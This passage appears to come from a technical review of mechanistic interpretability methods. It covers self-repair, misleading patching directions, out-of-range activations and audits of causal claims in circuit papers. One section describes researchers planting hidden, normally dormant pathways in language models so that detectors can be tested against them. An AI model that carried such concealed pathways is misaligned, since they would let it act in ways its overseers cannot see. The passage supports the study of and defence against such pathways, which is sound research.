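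"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" examined the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers of several model families, later components partly compensated when the head was removed. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. For head 20.14 of Pythia-410M, the direct effect was not clearly correlated with the change in the logit when the head was removed.

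Some compensation occurs even where no later head or MLP can respond, because the final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that depends on its length. If removing a head changes the scale to $S'$, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so a 2% change of scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. The scale tends to fall because a useful head often writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its output shortens the stream. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with values from other text, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros.

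Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount.

Individual MLP neurons also contribute to the compensation. Of the 11,008 neurons in Llama-7B's last MLP, the one that compensated most offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons respond on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens, so an experimenter can't remove the problem by freezing the same few neurons every time.

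Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it leaves nothing for the others to do. The backup heads fit this idea because they copy names on some ordinary text, and start copying names in the indirect-object task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. If the idea is right, removing the name movers puts the backup heads in a fairly familiar situation. Previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have such substitutes, although this is only an informal observation.

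How much self-repair a score includes depends on what the test holds fixed:

| Test of one head's effect on the logits | Later heads respond | Later MLPs respond | Final scale responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patching from the head to the logits, as Wang and colleagues do it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Patching only the path straight from the head to the output | No | No | Yes |
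| Direct effect with the scale held fixed | No | No | No |

Partial compensation may not change a circuit much. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit analysis only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Borderline heads can still be misclassified. On a narrow task, the compensation can also be almost complete, as it was for the name movers.

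### A direction that works through an idle neuron

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allow a hypothesis to split an activation into its projection onto a direction and a remainder. If $h_r$ and $h_c$ are the activations on the reference and counterfactual inputs, patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$h_r + \big((h_c - h_r) \cdot v\big)\, v.$$

Researchers often look for $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts the direction by gradient descent until patching along it produces the desired output. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024) that patching along a direction found this way can produce that output through a part of the model that normally does nothing for the task.

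Their smallest example is a linear network with three hidden neurons. On input $x$ the neurons take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $h_3 - 2h_2$, which equals $x$. The output does not depend on the first neuron. The second can affect the output, but it is zero on every input, so the third alone seems to determine the output.

With a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 5, the activations differ by $(4, 0, 4)$. We patch along $v = (1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves the third neuron unchanged. The projection of the difference onto $v$ is $4/\sqrt{2}$, and adding that multiple of $v$ to the reference activations $(1, 0, 1)$ gives $(3, -2, 1)$. The output is then $1 + 4 = 5$, the same as for the counterfactual input. The difference in the first neuron has pushed the second to −2, a value it never takes without patching. Patching only the first neuron or only the second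 leaves the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They patched between indirect-object sentences that differ only in which name comes first, to try to make the model prefer the wrong name. MLP 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which supply the position signal, and the name movers, which use it. The table shows the results for this MLP and for the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token.

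| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All of the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

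Replacing all of MLP 8's activations with those from the other sentence slightly strengthens the original answer, yet a single direction inside MLP 8 appears to carry the position signal. When the researchers repeated the search in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. The result therefore depends more on the MLP's location in the network than on what it has learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because earlier signals at that position can't bypass it.

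### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Geiger is an author of both papers.

Their reply treats the small network as computing $x - x + x$, which copies the input in two ways. The arithmetic supports this. If we split the hidden activation into its projection onto $v$ and a remainder, the projection contributes $x$ to the output and the remainder contributes 0, so the path through $v$ carries the whole output in that graph. The same ambiguity arose when we wrote $2x$ as $5x - 3x$.

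Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that removes the part of a direction that later weights map to zero. When they apply it to the third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal, patching moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, or 20% of the full effect. The suspicious direction $v$ keeps 40%, so the test ranks the two the wrong way round. They say the original code rescales the remaining part to length 1. With that rescaling, both directions keep their full effect and the test can't separate them, though Wu and colleagues expect the rescaling to strengthen their objection.

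In GPT-2, patching all of MLP 8 and randomising its weights both support the same conclusion as this test. It is less clear how often the problem would mislead a careful researcher. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that reverses only 4.2% of predictions as the result of a failed search. Makelov and colleagues reply that a single component can't be expected to reverse many predictions when several components share the signal. A second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, found directions with stronger effects, but it fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted this way may only produce one particular answer.

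### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their restoration experiments to choose which MLP to edit, on the assumption that if patching shows where a model stores a fact, that is a good place to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. For each fact, they compared the benefit of restoring a layer with the success of an edit at that layer.

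At layer 6, the default choice for editing, the correlation between restoration results and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%. One reason for the small increase is that edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance presumably comes from failures at that layer. Even so, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

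Hase and colleagues did find a correlation when the edit resembled the restoration experiment and aimed to recover the true answer despite noise on the subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the restoration results to choose the layer.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. Let $u_r$ and $u_c$ be an MLP's hidden activations on the two prompts and $W$ its output matrix. Patching along $v$ changes the MLP's output by $cWv$, where $c = (u_c - u_r) \cdot v$. One can make the same change permanently by editing the matrix to

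$$W' = W + (cWv)\,b^\top, \qquad b^\top u_r = 1.$$

An edit can therefore work through a normally idle route in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Unlike the patch, the edit also acts on every other token, but in GPT-2 XL this made a negligible difference to the predictions. Hase and colleagues' result could arise this way, but these findings don't show that the edits in GPT-J worked through such a route.

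### When patched states leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one, for almost any shape of the set of natural states. For example, if the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc. The exception is a box aligned with the coordinates, where every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others. In path patching, the coordinates correspond to the outputs of separate components, which are rarely so independent.

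Leaving the natural range is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later computation. If $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, and nothing after $W$ can change. The harm also depends on the claim. A difference that cancels inside a layer doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it can undermine a claim about one of the layer's parts.

A small network that Grant and colleagues built shows a harmful case. Its three units are

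$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network answers "class A" if the units add up to more than zero. The first four rows of the table are its natural states.

| State | $h$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
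| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, plus the average difference between the classes | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class A, case 1, with $h_2$ from case 2 | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Adding the average difference between the classes is a common intervention, and here it gives the expected answer, "class A". But the answer comes entirely from $u_3$, which is zero in every natural state. Ordinary patching can also activate this unit, as the last row shows. Each number in that state comes from a real input of class A, but their sum is four times the largest sum in any natural state.

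An unnatural state can also seem harmless until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the patched state still gives "class A" while a separate context value is below 0.75. Above 0.75, it gives a third class, which the unpatched network never gives while the value is below 1.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in DAS by adding a training term that pulls patched states towards the average of natural states with the same meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. The term doesn't specifically target harmful departures, and the researchers acknowledge they have no general way to identify those.

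### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created known harmful cases by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway has a threshold just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt produces, so it stays inactive in ordinary runs and doesn't change the model's answers. An intervention can push the model past this threshold. If the intervention produces the desired answer, but the answer reverses when the pathway is turned off, the intervention succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

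The tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". Liu and Chen scored detectors across about 1.4 million interventions by the probability that they rate a randomly chosen intervention that succeeded through the wrong mechanism as more suspicious than a genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5. Some pathways drive individual neurons outside their natural ranges, while others spread over 128 neurons that each stay within range, so only the combination is unnatural.

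| Detector | Neurons leave their ranges | Only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the patched state from natural ones | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Effect of adding the unnatural part to natural states | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations towards similar natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

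Distance often does worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Their detector limits every later MLP neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. The high scores in the middle column partly follow from the detector's design, since limiting the neurons nearly switches off the planted pathway. No detector reliably passes the harder test in the last column.

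Searching for a direction makes the problem worse. When DAS ran on the pronoun task in models with pathways of the first kind, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural later activity reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

Liu and Chen also checked the models without planted pathways. Swapping the residual stream at one position never produced a success that depended heavily on neurons outside their ranges, and for ordinary DAS the share was at most 0.8%. But for a version of DAS barred from the most obvious directions, about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. The low rates elsewhere don't rule out cases in which only the combination is unnatural, because the check catches at most 2.6% of such cases when they are planted. They didn't test path patching, which can mix two inputs at many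 more places than a swap at one position.

### Whole paths and closely matched inputs

Path patching avoids some of these problems because the experimenter can choose which later components respond to the patch. Patching only a name mover's direct path to the logits prevents the backup heads from compensating, but they can still compensate if every path through it is patched. Rushing and Nanda suggest using path patching, avoiding zero ablation and freezing the normalisation scale. But with the scale frozen, the result is no longer exactly what the model would compute from the patched residual stream.

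Closely matched inputs also change the stream's length less, so normalisation hides less, and they tend to reduce the interaction between patched and unpatched parts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same counterfactual input for all unimportant paths, which limits each run to values from two inputs. If the paths run through heads and MLPs chosen in advance, no optimiser has searched for a direction that happens to give the right output. Circuits found by learning which edges to keep are less protected from this problem. The three-edge indirect-object circuit, which works through a negative name mover when almost everything else is off, may be a similar artefact.

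However, similar inputs do not guarantee natural states. The two class A states in Grant and colleagues' network differ in only two coordinates, but mixing them still activates an otherwise inactive unit. Very similar inputs can also leave part of the mechanism unchanged, as happened with the induction heads when the counterfactual sentence only swapped the names. An experimenter could check whether later neurons leave their natural ranges in a path-patched run, but this check would miss unnatural combinations of individually normal values, which mixing two real inputs can easily produce.

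## What published circuit papers state about their assumptions

A patching result supports a claim about how a model normally works only if certain conditions hold, such as the patch not activating a pathway that is usually idle. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether researchers state such conditions. They chose ten papers to cover several kinds of method. Three concern patching or circuit search: the indirect-object paper, the ACDC paper, and the one by Makelov and colleagues on misleading directions. Three others use sparse autoencoders or transcoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features. Two concern causal abstraction, and two concern probing, which looks for concepts in a model's activations.

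One person coded each paper on four questions.

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and give a basis for it? | None does both; two make an explicit claim without a basis, eight only imply one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions behind the claim? | None has a section on them; six discuss them in part, four not at all |
| Does the paper test whether an assumption is false? | None does; three report a partial sensitivity check |
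| Does it treat a validation score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without stating separate assumptions? | Five do, three do so in part, two don't |

Only two papers keep validation separate, one by Makelov and colleagues and one on the reliability of probing. The separation was their subject, since both study how validation scores mislead.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers can't show how common the problem is. Some of their codes are also debatable. Lin and Liu record no test of assumptions for Wang and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and reported that it failed. Lin and Liu also fault them for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised only later.

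Counting section headings can miss what a paper discloses. The path patching paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which is not in the sample, has no section called "identification assumptions", but its limitations section covers incomplete lists of paths, untested inputs and rare failures.

### Thirty abstracts and two coders

For a larger check, two people independently coded 30 papers on the same questions. The table gives their raw agreement and Cohen's kappa.

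| Question | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 80% | 0.56 |
| Assumptions stated | 57% | 0.26 |
| Test of an assumption | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation score used as causal support | 77% | 0.43 |

Neither coder found a section on identification assumptions in any paper. If the coders' disagreements are resolved in the papers' favour, 19 papers used a validation score as causal support; if they are resolved against the papers, 26 did. By the lenient count, two of the seven patching papers did this, the lowest share of any group, compared with all six papers on sparse autoencoders.

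However, the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. They could not have seen a section in the main text, so finding none in 30 papers adds almost nothing to the result for the original ten. Abstracts also have little room for the caveats that distinguish a validation score from a causal claim, so the count of 19 to 26 might have been lower if the coders had read the full texts.

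When another coder recoded the 30 records, agreement with the settled answers on stated assumptions was barely above chance (kappa = 0.08). Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case, because clear statements would be easy to recognise. It could equally mean that the abstracts contained too little information or that the coding rules were vague.

### An audit of full texts

For *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) used language models, with some human checking, to read 50 papers in full. They compared the wording of 186 claims with the evidence behind each, using three levels: correlations, effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case. The third level also included claims to have found a unique or necessary mechanism. The wording was stronger than the method supports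 in 53.5% of claims (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Circuit-discovery papers had the highest average rate, 64%, typically because they described a patching result as having found "the circuit".

This figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. "The circuit" may just be a name for the circuit the researchers found, and the coding ignored hedges such as "may encode". Excluding claims that counted as too strong only because of such conventional wording lowers the rate to 47.0%. Repeating the coding with the same model and a fixed prompt gave 41.9%. Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" on the top level in their coding rules, but their checklist for authors uses "X encodes Y" as an example of a correlational claim. They warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

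### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu distinguish validation, which shows what changed under an intervention, from identification, which explains why that change singles out one mechanism. The 87% score that Wang and colleagues reported for the indirect-object circuit is validation. Concluding that its 26 heads are *the* way GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects also requires a reason to exclude other circuits that would score equally well.

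A higher validation score is not always a reason to prefer one circuit over another. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports pairs of equally large circuits in which the one with the higher faithfulness score reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well. The test replaces everything outside the circuit, so the higher score may go to the circuit that the replacement disrupts less. In some cases, the worse circuit also scored higher than the reference circuit in a benchmark where the mechanism is known. This happened with KL divergence, logit differences and probability differences.

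For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

- **Circuit completeness:** the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the score reflects the property of interest.

The assumptions a researcher needs depend on the claim. A list of components can be sufficient without being complete, as the example of the five voters shows. A researcher who claims to have found the whole mechanism does need completeness, which is then part of the claim and needs its own test. Pathway exclusivity, the hardest of the three to check, matters whenever a researcher draws conclusions about ordinary runs from patched ones. Metric sufficiency fails if, for example, a researcher uses the logit difference between two names to explain why the model outputs a name at all.

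### A network is not a population

Lin and Liu take their proposal from econometrics, where authors explain early on why a comparison reveals a cause. An economist who compares the wages of people with and without degrees has to assume something about ability, which nobody has fully measured and which may affect both wages and who gets a degree. The strongest objection to the proposal is that neural networks have no such hidden variables.

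*Identifying Conditional Causal Effects* (2012) states that researchers can compute all causal effects without experiments if they know the causal graph and observe every variable in it. Unobserved variables can prevent this. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) explains that a network's computation graph can serve as the full causal graph, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that nothing in the network is random once the input and the intervention are fixed. Researchers can also measure effects in a network directly instead of inferring them from observation.

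The objection also weakens part of the argument by Joshi and colleagues. They hold that patching isn't enough to establish that a particular output would have changed without some component, because that claim requires specifying what stays fixed. In a network, an experimenter can specify this and rerun the same prompt. But their warning does apply to an average over many prompts, which doesn't show whether the output would have changed on any one of them.

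*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the effect of a fully specified patch has a single correct value. This removes the problem of hidden common causes, but rival circuits remain a problem. A large effect does not establish that the mechanism is located in the patched component, because several pathways may each be enough to produce the behavior.

An exact measurement still has to be interpreted. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the gap between a model's score and its circuit's score is the effect of patching everything outside the circuit. That effect includes the interactions among those components, so a small gap doesn't show that each of them matters little. Researchers also have to generalise beyond the sampled prompts, and from patched runs to ordinary ones.

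Researchers can investigate most of these remaining questions by experiment, so an account of what they tested is more useful than a list of assumptions. Lin and Liu ask authors to state in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, say what would count against each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed. The last two requests are the most useful for path patching because a reader can act on them by running another test.

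*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute in which such detail would probably have helped. Two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could fill in the required section with boilerplate.

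### One path claim stated in full

The final induction hypothesis of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows what a full statement could look like. Here $i$ is the position where the model makes a prediction and $j$ is an earlier position that an induction head may attend to. The researchers set no pass mark, so the 70% in the table is only an example.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | On web text, the listed paths account for at least 70% of the effect that heads 1.5 and 1.6 have on the loss |
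| Model | A transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs, trained on OpenWebText |
| Graph | Separate nodes for heads and token positions, separate query, key and value inputs, and the loss at each token as output |
| Paths to the value at $j$ | From token $j$, through any layer 0 head or around layer 0 |
| Paths to the query at $i$ | From token $i$, through any layer 0 head or around layer 0; from the two tokens before it, through any layer 0 head |
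| Paths to the key at $j$ | From the three tokens before $j$, through any layer 0 head; for head 1.5 also from token $j$, through any layer 0 head or around layer 0 |
| Input pairs | Reference: the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web pages held out from training. Counterfactual: a random text from the same set |
| Replacement value | All other paths through the two heads receive the same counterfactual text; paths that avoid both heads keep the reference text |
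| Metric | Average absolute change in loss per token, divided by the 0.702 that results from changing every path through the two heads, and subtracted from one |
| Score | 73.5%, which leaves an average change of about 0.19 per token unexplained |
| Not tested | Other kinds of text, later positions, whether every listed path is needed, whether other sets do as well, what the heads compute, and whether mixing two texts produces unusual attention patterns |
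| Result that would count against it | A score clearly below 70% on new web pages |

The new pages matter because the choice of paths, like the example threshold, already reflects the results on the old ones.

The number of listed paths also affects how well the score supports the claim. The song lyric used earlier has 13 tokens up to the first "bad" and 17 up to the last "so". For this pair of positions, head 1.5 has $105 + 105 + 137 = 347$ possible paths to its value, key and query. The claim lists $9 + 33 + 25 = 67$ of them. If random sets of 67 paths scored about as well, a score of 73.5% would be little evidence for this particular selection.

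If a quite different set of the same size got an equal score, that would refute only the stronger claim that the two heads affect the loss only through the listed paths. The table also leaves out the idea that head 1.5 "parrots" earlier words. To test that idea, an experimenter would have to predict which words the head promotes when the preceding words match nothing earlier in the text, and check the prediction on new pages.
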